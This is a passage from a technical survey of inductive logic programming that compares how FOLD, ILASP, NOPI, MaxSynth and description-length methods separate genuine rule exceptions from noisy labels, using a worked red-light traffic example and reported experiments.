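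To keep track of the direction, NOPI considers only polar programs. In a polar program, the number of negations between the main conclusion and a given invented predicate is either always even or always odd. For `inv1` above, it is always one. A program with the rule `f :- inv1, not inv1` is not polar, because it uses `inv1` both with and without negation. Cerna and Cropper prove that for any stratified program there is a polar one that gives the same main conclusions, so the restriction loses no expressive power compared with FOLD. Unlike ILASP, however, NOPI cannot learn programs with several answer sets.

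Cerna and Cropper tested NOPI on 23 tasks that require negation and invented predicates. It scored 100% on 22 of them and 92% on the other. They compared it with Popper, Aleph and Metagol-SN. Like FOLD, Metagol-SN learns a rule and then swaps the positive and negative examples to learn its exceptions, but Metagol-SN requires the user to supply templates for the rules.

| Task | NOPI | Popper | Aleph | Metagol-SN |
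|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zendo: all the pieces are red | 100% | 55% | 67% | 0% |
| Zendo: the largest piece is red | 100% | 0% | 45% | 0% |
| Symmetric difference of two sets | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

All the systems could negate the predicates in the background knowledge, such as `red`. NOPI's lead over Popper therefore comes from negating predicates that it invented. The comparison with Aleph is less informative, because Aleph ran with its default settings and can't invent predicates. The better pruning also saved time. NOPI took 31 seconds on the symmetric difference task, compared with 72 for a version that discarded only the failed program.

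The tasks favoured NOPI by design. NOPI did worse than Popper on other tasks that did not need negated invented predicates. Cerna and Cropper attribute this to NOPI's larger hypothesis space, which contains more wrong programs that happen to fit the examples. They do not yet have a way to detect in advance whether a task needs negated invented predicates.

NOPI invents predicates without the declarations that ILASP requires, and it does not list every possible rule before it starts. One of the Zendo tasks had about ten billion possible rules, far too many for ILASP to list. But a solution in NOPI must cover every positive example and no negative ones, so NOPI finds no solution on the red-light data because of v40.

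### When a missing fact is unknown

FOLD and ILASP both evaluate their rules with negation as failure, so an unrecorded fact counts as false. How much this matters depends on how the learner treats missing facts. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, describe a case in which Tweety and Oliver are birds, but only Tweety is recorded as flying. In the usual setting, a learner may conclude that birds fly and predict that Oliver does too. In what they call the nonmonotonic setting, which has nothing to do with learning exceptions despite its name, the learner may state only what is true of all the recorded data, so Oliver's missing record rules out "birds fly".

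Gaps are a serious problem in knowledge graphs such as Wikidata, which are large collections of facts about people, places and other things. These graphs contain few negative facts and omit many true ones. For example, if a graph doesn't record where somebody lives, it doesn't follow that they live nowhere.

In 2016 Mohamed Gad-Elrab and colleagues proposed a way to learn exceptions from such data by revising rules that a Horn learner has already found. One of their examples is the rule that people live where their spouses live, unless they are researchers.

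1. Take a Horn rule and find all the cases to which it applies.
2. Separate the cases in which the graph contains the predicted fact from those in which the fact is missing.
3. Look for features that occur in the second group but never in the first. These are the possible exceptions.
4. Rank them by how much they improve the rule, and add the best one as a negated condition.

The ranking also takes other rules into account. If one rule predicts that somebody is a researcher, that prediction can trigger the exception in the rule about spouses.

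In the red-light data, suppose the graph records that 39 vehicles stopped and has no record of whether the other nine did. The rule "vehicles stop" applies to all 48 vehicles, and the graph confirms 81% of its predictions. The only vehicles with sirens are eight of those nine, so adding `not siren(X)` to the rule leaves 40 vehicles and raises the confirmed share to 97.5%.

This method finds the same exception as FOLD and ILASP but treats v40 differently. FOLD lists v40 as an exception, and ILASP accepts it as an error. Here the rule is used to fill gaps in the graph, so it predicts that v40 stopped and that the graph is missing this fact. That would be a sensible guess if the observer had looked away for a moment, but in our example v40 ran the light. Nothing in the graph distinguishes the two situations.

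The method adds only negated conditions and has no abnormality predicate, so unlike FOLD and ILASP, it can't express an exception that applies only when two features occur together.

Possibilistic logic programs attach a degree of certainty to each fact and rule. A conclusion is as certain as the least certain fact or rule in its proof. For example, if "vehicles stop unless they have a siren on" has a certainty of 0.9, and the observer is 0.7 certain that v1 is a vehicle, the conclusion that v1 stops has a certainty of 0.7. These numbers rank statements by how firmly we hold them, and need not reflect how often vehicles stop. A method from 2025 learns such programs from partial descriptions of their answer sets, much as ILASP learns ordinary ones. Its rules can therefore express a default that is less than certain, unlike those of FOLD and ILASP.

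## How is a systematic exception told from an isolated violation?

Most learners that separate systematic exceptions from isolated violations compare the length of a description of the exceptions with the length of a list of them. "Vehicles with a siren on" is shorter than the names of eight vehicles, and would be no longer if it covered eighty. Only its name distinguishes v40 from other vehicles, so writing v40 into the rule as an exception takes about as much space as recording it as an error.

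We can measure this in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits. Suppose a friend knows the rule "vehicles stop" and all the recorded facts, and we want to tell them which nine of the 48 vehicles did not stop. There are about 1.7 billion ways to choose nine vehicles from 48, so a plain list takes 30.6 bits.

Adding "unless they have a siren on" to the rule takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, because there are three predicates and each can be negated. One error remains among the other 40 vehicles, and identifying it takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits. The total falls from 30.6 bits to 7.9.

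Making v40 an exception as well does not compress the data, unlike the siren exception. Picking its name from 60 road users takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.9 bits and saves only the 5.3 bits needed to report v40 as an error. The calculation leaves out small terms, such as the bits needed to state how many errors there are, but these do not change the outcome.

### The compression test

Closed-world specialisation, an early method, repairs a rule by listing its counterexamples under an invented predicate. It can turn any error into an exception, so if some labels are wrong, the repaired program will reproduce them all. Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain saw in 1992 that non-monotonic learning on its own would fit all the noise, and they added a compression test to decide which errors to treat as exceptions.

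Their measure uses a Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads one tape and writes another. The input tape holds the program and the instructions for proving each example, and the output tape holds the examples themselves. A program compresses the examples if the input tape is shorter than the output tape. Examples that no program can compress count as noise. The input tape must include the instructions because a program that proves almost anything can be very short, but it needs long instructions to pick out the examples that actually occurred.

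In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992) report that the method reliably classed the noise they had added as incompressible. It also identified more significant rules than other significance tests did.

One test problem for this work was a chess endgame with deliberately wrong labels. Imperial College London's *Learning rules from chess databases* describes the task, in which the learner has to recognise illegal positions with White to move and only the White king, White rook and Black king on the board. A position is illegal if, for example, the Black king is in check, because Black should have dealt with the check on the previous move. The background knowledge contains only two predicates for comparing rows and columns, `lt` ("is less than") and `adj` ("is next to").

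The rules of chess contain a default with an exception here. If the rook and the Black king are in the same column, the position is illegal, unless the White king stands between them and blocks the check. We could write this as:

```
illegal(A,B,C,D,C,F) :- not ab(A,B,C,D,F).
ab(C,B,C,D,F)        :- lt(D,B), lt(B,F).
ab(C,B,C,D,F)        :- lt(F,B), lt(B,D).
```

The six arguments of `illegal` are, in order, the column and row of the White king, the rook and the Black king. The repeated C in the first line puts the rook and the Black king in the same column. The other two lines put the White king in that column too, with its row between theirs.

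This exception is rare. If we place the three pieces at random 10,000 times, the rook and the Black king share a column in about 1,250 positions, and only about 21 of those are legal because the White king blocks the check. If we then flip 5% of the labels, about 60 illegal positions in this group are wrongly labelled "legal", roughly three times the number of real exceptions. A learner that ignored small groups of counterexamples would discard both the exceptions and the errors. Compression can separate them, because two short rules describe all the blocked checks, while the 60 wrong labels are scattered over the board.

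The learner's vocabulary matters as much as the number of cases. Without `lt`, the learner could not express "between" and would have to list the blocked checks one by one, as it would the noise.

### When an exception pays for itself

ILASP applies the same idea by adding the length of the program to the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. This gives a simple break-even rule. Suppose an exception makes the program k literals longer and corrects n examples, each with a penalty of w, without spoiling any others. The score rises by k and falls by nw, so ILASP prefers the program with the exception if

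nw > k

If nw = k, the two programs tie and ILASP may return either one. If the examples have different penalties, the sum of those penalties replaces nw.

The siren exception adds one literal if we write it directly into the rule and three if we use an abnormality predicate. Either version lowers the total score at any penalty ILASP accepts, because penalties are positive whole numbers and the eight siren examples would otherwise add at least eight.

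For v40, the result depends on whether the user allows names. Suppose the hypothesis space includes the condition `is(X,v40)`, which is true only of v40. ILASP can then consider:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X), not is(X,v40).
```

This rule has four literals and no errors. Without its last condition, it has three literals and one error. With a penalty of 1, both versions score 4. With a penalty of 2, the full rule still scores 4 but the shorter one scores 5, so ILASP learns the exception for v40.

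| Exception | Examples corrected (n) | Extra literals (k) | Lowest penalty at which ILASP learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens, written directly | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Sirens, through `ab` | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| v40, written directly | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| v40, through `ab` | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The penalty is therefore the number of literals the user is willing to write to get one more example right. Setting it at 2 means that a single violation justifies its own condition, if the vocabulary can express one.

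ILASP is more likely than the calculation in bits to mistake an isolated violation for a systematic exception here, because it counts `is(X,v40)` as one literal, the same as `siren(X)`. Encoding the name takes more than twice as many bits as encoding the siren condition, and the gap widens as the number of road users grows. The usual safeguard is to leave names out of the hypothesis space.

An exception may also make the program misclassify examples it had right. If there are m of these, the condition becomes (n − m)w > k. Suppose three of the eight vehicles with sirens were returning to the station and stopped at the light. The siren exception would then correct five examples and misclassify three, a net gain of two. With a penalty of 1, that is enough to justify the direct version, which adds one literal, but not the version with `ab`. If four of the eight had stopped, the net gain would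 be zero, and no penalty would be high enough to justify either version.

### How many cases make an exception?

The break-even rule also gives the number of ambulance examples ILASP needs to learn the exception. With a penalty of 1, two are enough for the direct version and four for the version with `ab`, regardless of the total number of road users.

FOLD requires only that some condition have a gain above zero, so one ambulance is enough for it to learn an exception. FOLD-SE's `tail` parameter sets the minimum share of the training examples that a rule must cover, 0.5% by default. The table gives the smallest number of vehicles with sirens that each method needs to learn the exception, assuming all the vehicles drive through the light.

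| Method | Among 60 road users | Among 2,000 road users |
|---|---|---|
| FOLD | 1 | 1 |
| ILASP, direct, penalty 1 | 2 | 2 |
| ILASP, through `ab`, penalty 1 | 4 | 4 |
| ILASP, through `ab`, penalty 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FOLD-SE, default `tail` | 1 | 10 |

A threshold set as a minimum share of the data misses small but genuine exceptions in large data sets. A fixed minimum number of cases keeps them, but a large data set also contains more violations, and a few may share a feature by chance.

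ILASP's rule can also keep it from learning a rare class, if predicting that class produces many false alarms. Law and colleagues found this problem in CAVIAR, a data set based on video of people in a public space. Annotators had marked when two people were meeting, and the task was to learn what starts and ends a meeting. The data contain 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments, and only 22 of them include a change in who was meeting. With a penalty of 1 for every example, a set of rules that predicted all 22 changes correctly would score worse than the empty program if it also made 22 mistakes elsewhere. Law and colleagues expected ILASP3 to learn nothing under those conditions.

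Law and colleagues gave the 22 examples a penalty of 100 each, which allows up to about 2,200 mistakes on the rest. ILASP3 then reached an F1 score of 0.842, compared with 0.792 for OLED, a system designed for this kind of data. ILASP3 raised fewer false alarms, but it found only 85% of the real cases, compared with OLED's 95%, and took 576 seconds to OLED's 107. Law and colleagues had also restricted ILASP3's rules using common-sense constraints, such as that a meeting can end only if one is in progress, so its higher F1 score may not come entirely from the penalties.

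Systems in this family still usually represent noise with penalties. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026), which uses FastLAS2, attaches penalties to its examples in the same way.

### Minimum description length

The principle behind these scores is minimum description length. It recommends the hypothesis that minimises L(h) + L(E|h), where L(h) is the length of the hypothesis and L(E|h) is the length of the examples once the hypothesis is known. Researchers disagree about how to measure the second part for logical rules. The 1992 studies used proofs on a Turing machine's tape. Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data*, simply count the errors:

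cost = number of literals + false positives + false negatives

This is ILASP's score with every penalty set to 1. Their system, MaxSynth, extends Popper, which searches for programs that make no errors. MaxSynth generates small programs, records which examples each one covers, and uses a MaxSAT solver, an optimisation program, to find the combination with the lowest score. Like ILASP, it guarantees the lowest score if it has time to finish.

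MaxSynth also uses the cost function to prune its search. If a rule is longer than the number of positive examples it covers, adding it can never lower the total cost, so MaxSynth discards the rule and all longer, more specific versions of it. On one game with 10% wrong labels, this kind of pruning cut the number of programs it tested from 21,025 to 136, and the time from 109 seconds to two.

MaxSynth learns only Horn rules, so on the red-light data it would learn at most "vehicles stop". Its errors are still useful evidence about the criterion because they show what a description-length learner gives up. In the iggp-md task, the learner has to work out the rules of a game from records of play. All the labels were correct. Popper found an 11-literal program that explained every example and was 100% accurate on new ones. MaxSynth chose a five-literal program that got two positive examples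 wrong and was 75% accurate.

The break-even rule explains this choice. The correct program needs six more literals and corrects only two examples, so it scores worse at a penalty of 1. It would be chosen if the penalty were at least 4, or if it corrected seven such examples instead of two. Hocquette and colleagues point out that minimum description length treats even perfect data as if they came from a simpler rule plus measurement errors. An exception that covers few examples but takes a long description will therefore be treated as noise, even if it is real.

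### Minimum message length

Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, replace the count of literals and errors with the length of an actual message in bits. The sender first states a hypothesis h, then the examples E, using a code that makes probable things short:

C(h, E) = −log₂ P(h) − log₂ P(E | h)

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the examples, and P(E | h) is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis includes two numbers for how often it is right, one for the cases it covers and one for the cases it does not.

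Sharma and colleagues use a small example to show how the parts add up, with the numbers from 0 to 9 as the possible cases. The positive examples are 2 and 5, the negative example is 3, and the rule is "X is an example if X is prime".

| Part of the message | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| The choice of the predicate `prime` | 2.0 |
| How often the rule is right | 6.5 |
| How many of the examples the rule covers | 3.6 |
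| Which three of the four primes appear | 2.0 |
| Their labels, two right and one wrong | 3.4 |
| Total | 17.5 |

The last part comes from an estimate that the rule is right 88% of the time when it applies. Two correct labels and one wrong one then have a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.093, which takes 3.4 bits to encode. The first part assumes that four of 16 background facts are about primes. The printed example lists only 14 facts, which would make this part 1.8 bits.

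ILASP and MaxSynth give every error the same penalty unless the user sets a different one. With this code, an error takes more bits if the rule is usually right. In the red-light data, "vehicles stop" is right for 39 of 48 vehicles. If we base the code on these observed frequencies, each error takes 2.4 bits and the labels of all 48 vehicles take 33.4 bits. Once the eight vehicles with sirens are exempt, the rule is right for 39 of the remaining 40. The error on v40 then takes 5.3 bits, but the labels of all 40 vehicles take only 6.7 bits.

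The penalty for a condition also varies, and Sharma and colleagues give a smaller one to a predicate that is true of many things. The red-light table contains 68 facts, of which 48 are about vehicles and eight about sirens, so their formula gives `vehicle` a penalty of 0.5 bits and `siren` a penalty of 3.1. If we added a predicate true only of v40, its penalty would be 6.1 bits. Their formula thus penalizes an exception rule that describes one individual about twice as much as one that describes the ambulances, while ILASP would penalize both equally. Sharma and colleagues do not learn exception rules themselves, because their programs, like MaxSynth's, have no negated conditions apart from a fixed wrapper that attaches the probabilities.

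Learning without negative examples is possible because the message also has to specify which cases appeared among the examples. Suppose the observer wrote down only the 39 road users that stopped. The rule "everyone stops" makes no errors on these data, and MaxSynth's cost function would accept it. But under this rule the message has to identify 39 road users out of 60, which takes 52.8 bits. The rule "vehicles stop" reduces this to 39 out of 48, which takes 30.6 bits, and adding an exception for sirens reduces it to 39 out of 40, which takes 5.3 bits. The absence of ambulances from the list is therefore evidence for the exception.

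That argument assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. If the observer had left out ambulances for some other reason, such as a bus in their lane blocking the view, the message would be just as short, but the exception would be wrong.

Sharma and colleagues compared the two cost functions on up to 30 tasks. For most of the comparison, they generated 10,000 random programs per task and selected the one each function scored best, so that search quality would not affect the result. The functions did not differ significantly on the standard tasks, but message length did better with fewer or less balanced examples. It led at all eight training sizes from one to 500 examples, by 6.8 percentage points with one example. It also had higher average accuracy in all 12 tests with different shares of positive examples, and the difference was significant in 11.

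In a more realistic test, a learner searched for programs with a low approximate message length. It scored 9.2 points higher than the same learner using MaxSynth's objective when all the examples were positive, and 25.9 points higher when all were negative. Unlike MaxSynth, the learner is not guaranteed to find the best program.

These results matter for exceptions because exceptions usually have few examples. But none of the tasks tested whether a learner can add an "unless" clause to a rule, so the advantage may not carry over.

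### Filtering before learning

Another way to use compression is to remove suspicious examples before learning. Researchers tried this in the 1990s on the same chess endgame. A filter removes examples whose absence makes the remaining data much easier to describe. Wrong labels removed this way cannot influence the choice of rules, whereas most other learners have to avoid overfitting while the wrong labels are still in the data.

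On the red-light data, the shortest program without errors has four literals if names are allowed. Removing v40 shortens it to three, because `not is(X,v40)` is no longer needed. Removing one ambulance doesn't shorten the program, because the siren condition is still needed for the other seven. The filter would have to remove all eight to save one literal. v40 is therefore the obvious candidate for an isolated violation, since removing it saves one literal, compared with an eighth of a literal per ambulance.

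If only one ambulance had come to the light, removing it would save one literal, just as removing v40 does, so the filter could not distinguish the two. ILASP with a penalty of 1 has the same problem, because adding an exception for a single ambulance scores the same as leaving it unexplained.

Filtering helps anyone who wants to read the rule as a norm, because it lists the examples it removed. On these data, the list contains only the driver who ran the light. With ILASP, the user has to compare the learned program with the labels to find that driver.

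### Tests with random wrong labels

The simplest way to test any of these criteria is to flip some labels at random in correct data and see whether the learner still finds the right program. Law and colleagues did this with ILASP3 on two problems.

In one experiment, ILASP3 had to learn a definition of Hamiltonian graphs. The researchers generated between 20 and 200 random graphs with one to four nodes, half of them Hamiltonian, and mislabelled 5%, 10% or 20% of them. They repeated each setup 50 times and tested the learned programs on 1,000 new graphs. Average accuracy was well over 90% even with 20% wrong labels, although ILASP3 needed more examples to reach that level as noise increased. With few examples, it was more likely to fit the noise or to ignore correct examples.

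In the other, the learner had to work out a traveller's preferences from pairs of journeys. Each traveller had between one and three rules, such as "walk as little as possible, then pay as little as possible". In half of the pairs the traveller preferred one journey, and in the other half the two were equally good. A wrong label reversed the preference or marked equally good journeys as unequal. Each pair had a penalty of 1. With up to 200 pairs, 20% of them wrongly labelled, average accuracy was over 90%, and ILASP3 took just over a minute.

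Accuracy hardly changed between 5% and 20% noise, so Law and colleagues suspected that the hypothesis space might contain only good answers, in which case a learner would do well whatever the labels were. They raised the noise to 40%, with up to 100 pairs, and accuracy fell to just under 80%, which was still higher than the accuracy of the labels. The drop showed that the space did contain bad answers, which ILASP3 had been avoiding at the lower noise levels.

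Hocquette and colleagues also flipped labels at random. They compared MaxSynth with Popper on 42 tasks, counting each noise level as a separate task. MaxSynth was significantly more accurate on 25, about equal on 13 and significantly worse on four.

| Task | Wrong labels | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 20% | 100% | 59% | 50% |
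| Second Zendo rule | none | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second Zendo rule | 20% | 100% | 58% | 60% |
| Reversing a list | none | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Reversing a list | 20% | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| iggp-md | none | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| iggp-md | 20% | 58% | 68% | 73% |

MaxSynth was still over 90% accurate on rock, paper, scissors with 30% of the labels wrong. Popper is a weak baseline under noise because it rejects any program that covers a negative example. Aleph tolerates errors, but it ran with its default settings, which ignore program length.

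Results on real data were more mixed. MaxSynth scored highest on three of four tasks about drugs for Alzheimer's disease, where nobody knows how many labels are wrong. On the fourth, the toxicity task, it scored 74% and Aleph scored 83%. MaxSynth had finished its search, so its program had the lowest possible cost, but Aleph's program predicted better despite having a higher cost.

Sharma and colleagues added between 10% and 50% noise to their 30 data sets and found no significant difference between message length and MaxSynth's cost function. They gave the selected examples a new label at random, so if positive and negative were equally likely, only about half of those labels changed. The message-length learner's settings for noisy tasks were based on an assumed error rate of about one in 5,000 predictions, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that a less optimistic assumption would improve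 its results.

All these experiments measure accuracy over all the test cases, which shows little about whether small exceptions survive. We can use the break-even rule to work this out for the red-light data. If each label is flipped with probability p, the siren exception will be wrong for any of the eight vehicles with sirens whose label becomes "stops". On average, its net gain falls from 8 to 8(1 − 2p). The table gives the chance that ILASP, with a penalty of 1, still selects "vehicles stop unless they have a siren on" over "vehicles stop".

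| Labels flipped | Average net gain | Chance of keeping the exception, written directly | Chance through `ab` |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 94% | 80% |
| 40% | 1.6 | 59% | 32% |

The default withstands noise better than the exception because more examples support it. With 40% of the labels flipped, about 24 of the 40 vehicles without sirens would still be labelled "stops", which is usually enough to support a short rule. Without the siren exception, the program would misclassify all eight vehicles with sirens but could still be 85% accurate on the true labels of the 60 road users. If there were 80 vehicles with sirens instead of eight, the chance of keeping the exception through `ab` at 40% noise would rise from 32% to about 93%.

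Random flips are also the easiest noise for a compression test, because the mislabelled examples share features only by coincidence and usually no short description covers them. If an observer always misread the behaviour of motorcycles, a short description would cover the errors, and the test would accept motorcycles as an exception.

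## When are exceptions and violations confused?

A learner may mistake a real exception for noise because few examples support it, or because the learner has no predicate for what those examples share. It may also mistake violations for an exception because they share a feature, even if only by chance.

### Rare exceptions look like noise

One remedy is to raise the penalties for getting rare cases wrong, as Law and colleagues did for the 22 changes among the 24,530 examples in the CAVIAR video data. With a penalty of 100 for each change, ILASP3 outscored OLED because 83% of its detections were correct, compared with 68% of OLED's.

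The figure of 100 was a judgment. For a different experiment, the same researchers used a formula that gives both classes the same total penalty:

penalty of a positive example = w × (number of negatives) / (number of examples)

penalty of a negative example = w × (number of positives) / (number of examples)

They set w to 100 so that accuracy would matter far more than program length. On CAVIAR, this formula would make each of the 22 changes count about 1,100 times as much as an ordinary example, instead of 100 times, though both weightings are reasonable. Missing all 22 would then be as bad as getting all the other 24,508 examples wrong, so ILASP3 would accept programs with many more false alarms.

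The CAVIAR labels show which cases are rare, but exceptions to a default are harder to pick out because they have the same label as violations. On the red-light data, the formula gives a penalty of 35 to each road user who stopped and 65 to each one who did not. The vehicles with sirens get 65, but so does v40. If the hypothesis space includes names, ILASP will then memorise v40. To give extra weight only to the vehicles with sirens, the user would already have to suspect that sirens matter, which the learner was supposed to find out.

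Another remedy is to let several learners vote on which examples to discard. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) train different learners on part of the data and check their predictions on the rest. A majority filter discards an example if more than half of the learners disagree with its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all of them do. Suppose three learners each misclassify a genuine exception independently with probability 0.3. The majority filter then discards the exception 22% of the time, and the consensus filter only 3%. But if each learner also has a 0.3 chance of agreeing with a wrong label, the consensus filter keeps 66% of the wrong labels, and the majority filter 22%. Because consensus filters discard fewer correctly labeled examples, Brodley and Friedl recommend them when data are scarce.

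They tested the filters on satellite records of land cover, after swapping some labels between classes that an expert considered easy to confuse. With 14% of the labels wrong, a nearest-neighbour classifier was 76.5% accurate without a filter, 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter.

Voting protects an exception only if at least one learner can classify it correctly. If only one ambulance had come to the red light, every learner that classified it would have been trained on data without sirens. All of them would predict that it stops, so even the consensus filter would discard it.

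### Patterned errors look like exceptions

Suppose eight taxis join the 60 road users at the light, and five of them drive through it. The background knowledge now includes the predicate `taxi`. With a penalty of 1, the two best rules score as follows:

| Rule | Length | Not covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles stop unless they have a siren on | 3 | v40 and the 5 taxis that ran the light | 9 |
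| Vehicles stop unless they have a siren on or are taxis | 4 | v40 and the 3 taxis that stopped | 8 |

ILASP learns the second rule:

```
stops(X) :- vehicle(X), not siren(X), not taxi(X).
```

The condition `not taxi(X)` adds one literal and three new errors but removes five old ones, so a higher penalty favors it more. At a penalty of 10, the rule that exempts taxis scores 44 and the shorter rule scores 63. If one of the five drivers had stopped, ILASP would have kept the shorter rule at any penalty. The scores would be the same whether the five drivers had broken the law, taxis were permitted to go, or the observer had misread what the taxis did.

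After FOLD learns the siren exception, it tries `taxi(X)`, which covers the five taxis that ran the light and the three that stopped. No recorded feature separates the two groups, so the published pseudocode lists the five by name as exceptions, and then v40. FOLD still predicts that the next taxi will stop. If all eight taxis had run the light, it would have made taxis an exception too.

Law and colleagues saw a similar reversal of a whole concept when they compared ILASP3 with δILP, a learner based on neural networks, with up to 90% of the labels wrong. When most of the labels for "less than" were wrong, ILASP3 learned "greater than or equal to". Law and colleagues argue that a learner should do this, since most of the evidence then supports the opposite rule. In the taxi example, ILASP reverses the default within just one group, because most taxis contradict it.

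Repeated observations can also produce a pattern. ILASP adds the penalty again each time an example occurs, so one taxi driver who runs the light on five days counts as much as five drivers who each run it once. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a related problem in a system that uses ILASP to learn the structure of an agent's task. An agent that stays in one place keeps getting the same unreliable reading, and the system treats each repetition as independent evidence. This had little effect in the paper's experiments. In traffic data, users could avoid the problem by dividing each driver's penalty among that driver's observations.

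Testing a rule on data held out from training does not expose this kind of mistake. Brodley and Friedl point out that if the same process labelled all the data, the test set contains the same systematic errors as the training set. If the next eight taxis behave like the first eight, the rule that exempts taxis will be right about five of them and the rule without the exemption will be right about three, so the test would favour the exemption. A second observer or a camera could reveal recording errors, but would confirm the pattern if the drivers really did run the light.

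No published experiment seems to test FOLD, ILASP or FastLAS on labels that are systematically wrong for one describable group. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that, for other classifiers, even a small share of wrong labels can reduce accuracy significantly if the errors depend on the features, although the same classifiers withstand much higher levels of uniformly random errors. The worst errors created a false boundary between the classes, far from the real one. An exemption for taxis would be such a boundary if the observer had misread the taxis.

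One response is to model the errors as systematic from the start, as *Learning from Rules Generalizing Labeled Exemplars* (2020) does. Its labels come from rules that may apply too widely, and a neural network learns where each rule should stop applying. The method does not learn logic programs.

The closest test of ILASP involves wrong descriptions instead of wrong labels. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) comba neural network that recognises images with ILASP and FastLAS. In one task, ILASP had to learn that the highest card of the first player's suit wins a round of a card game. The network had trained on a standard deck, but the researchers replaced some cards with ones from other decks. On a Captain America deck, the network identified 7% of the cards correctly, yet it was at least 95% confident in 96% of its answers.

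ILASP still learned much more accurate rules than the other methods when up to 90% of the data came from unfamiliar decks. Beyond that level, its accuracy on the milder changes was between about 70% and 100%, while methods with the same amount of data fell to about 40%. This is partly because misread cards sometimes still gave the right winner, which left ILASP some correct examples. The misreadings also probably didn't fit any short rule about who wins. The taxis do fit a short rule, so this result gives little reason to expect ILASP to do as well with them.

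Cunnington and colleagues also set each example's penalty according to the network's confidence, so that doubtful examples would count for less. With the ordinary network, this worked no better than a constant penalty, because the network assigned high confidence even to its wrong predictions. It helped with a network designed to represent uncertainty, most clearly on the hardest deck. The method would not help with an observer who misreads every taxi and is sure of each reading.

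### Missing vocabulary makes an exception look like noise

Shakerin and colleagues add one example to their data about birds: a jet flies. The background knowledge contains no facts about the jet, so FOLD lists it by name:

```
fly(X)  :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
fly(X)  :- member(X, [jet]).
ab0(X)  :- penguin(X).
```

The jet is described as noisy data, although its label is correct. The background knowledge lacks a fact such as `plane(jet)`. With that fact, the condition `plane(X)` would have a gain of 0.74, compared with 0.30 for `bird(X)`, and FOLD would learn that planes fly. The jet is outside the rule about birds rather than an exception to it, but exceptions can also be mistaken for noise when a fact that distinguishes them is missing.

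If nobody had recorded the sirens at the red light, the eight emergency vehicles would have the same description as v40 and the 39 cars that stopped. ILASP would learn "vehicles stop" with nine errors, and a reader would conclude that nine of the 48 drivers had run the light. Changing the penalties would not recover the exception, because no available predicate describes it. Cropper and Dumančić count errors in the background knowledge as a separate type of noise, but most noise tests for these learners change only the labels.

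Recent work uses large language models to propose the missing predicates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, tested this on nine types of poker hand, such as a pair or a straight. They disguised each hand as a train and each card as a carriage, so that the language models could not rely on what they knew about poker. The method works as follows:

1. Check whether Aleph can find a general rule with the existing predicates.
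2. If it cannot, show a language model five positive and two negative examples and ask it to define new predicates.
3. Run the definitions in Prolog, a logic programming language, and return any errors and the results for each example to the model.
4. Let the model revise its definitions, with at most three rounds in all.
5. Give the new predicates to Aleph, which learns the final rule.

A trial succeeded only if the system learned the correct rule. The percentages below are averages over seven language models.

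| Set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, each card in a fixed position | 6 of 9 hands |
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 hands |
| With predicates from a language model, unchecked | 58% |
| With predicates that the model criticised itself | 73% |
| With predicates checked in Prolog | 80% |
| Checked in Prolog, but without reusing earlier predicates | 67% |

For a pair, the models invented a predicate meaning "two different cards have the same rank". Aleph could not express this with the original predicates because it could not state that the two cards were different. For a straight, the invented predicate required five consecutive ranks and counted the ace as 1, so it missed the straight from ten to ace. Aleph added a separate rule for that hand. This is the closest the experiment came to an exception. None of the nine tasks required the system to learn a default with an "unless"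 clause.

Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, learn rules from written descriptions. One language model designs the predicates, a second criticises them, and a third translates the text into facts, from which MaxSynth learns the rules. With 10% of the training labels flipped at random, the system averaged 82% to 85% accuracy across two tasks, depending on the language model. On the simpler task, deciding which shoes suit a business occasion, the system scored 88%, while a method in which language models write the rules themselves scored 95% to 98%. On Zendo, which involves relations between pieces, the system scored 77% to 81% and the other method only 47% to 60%. MaxSynth learns only Horn rules, so this experiment did not test exceptions either.

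Both studies used language models older than the best now available, so current success rates may be higher. But better models would not remove a limitation that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) identifies. Formal checks can show that a proposed predicate is consistent with the stated premises, but not that it corresponds to anything real. A model might explain v40 with a predicate such as `in_a_hurry`, and a program that uses it could pass every check on the 60 road users.

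New predicates also require relevant information. A language model could guess from the word "jet" that a jet is a plane, but not from the name "v41" that a vehicle had its siren on. If the records do not mention sirens or anything related to them, somebody has to observe the traffic again.

### Chance patterns look like exceptions

Adding predicates creates the opposite risk. With enough features, one of them will fit a few violations by accident. Suppose we record irrelevant features of the vehicles, such as a roof rack or a dented door, each of which is true of 5% of vehicles and has nothing to do with stopping. The chance that a given feature is true of v40 and of none of the 39 cars that stopped is

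0.05 × 0.95³⁹ ≈ 0.0068

That chance is less than 1% for each feature we record, but with 100 features, the chance that at least one singles out v40 is 49%. FOLD would then describe v40 by that feature instead of by name, and ILASP would learn the exception at a penalty of 2 or more.

At a penalty of 1, ILASP needs a net gain of at least two examples, which v40 alone cannot provide. The last column shows the chance that some feature would reach that gain if two more cars had run the light.

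| Irrelevant features | Some feature singles out v40 | With three violators, some feature has a net gain of two or more |
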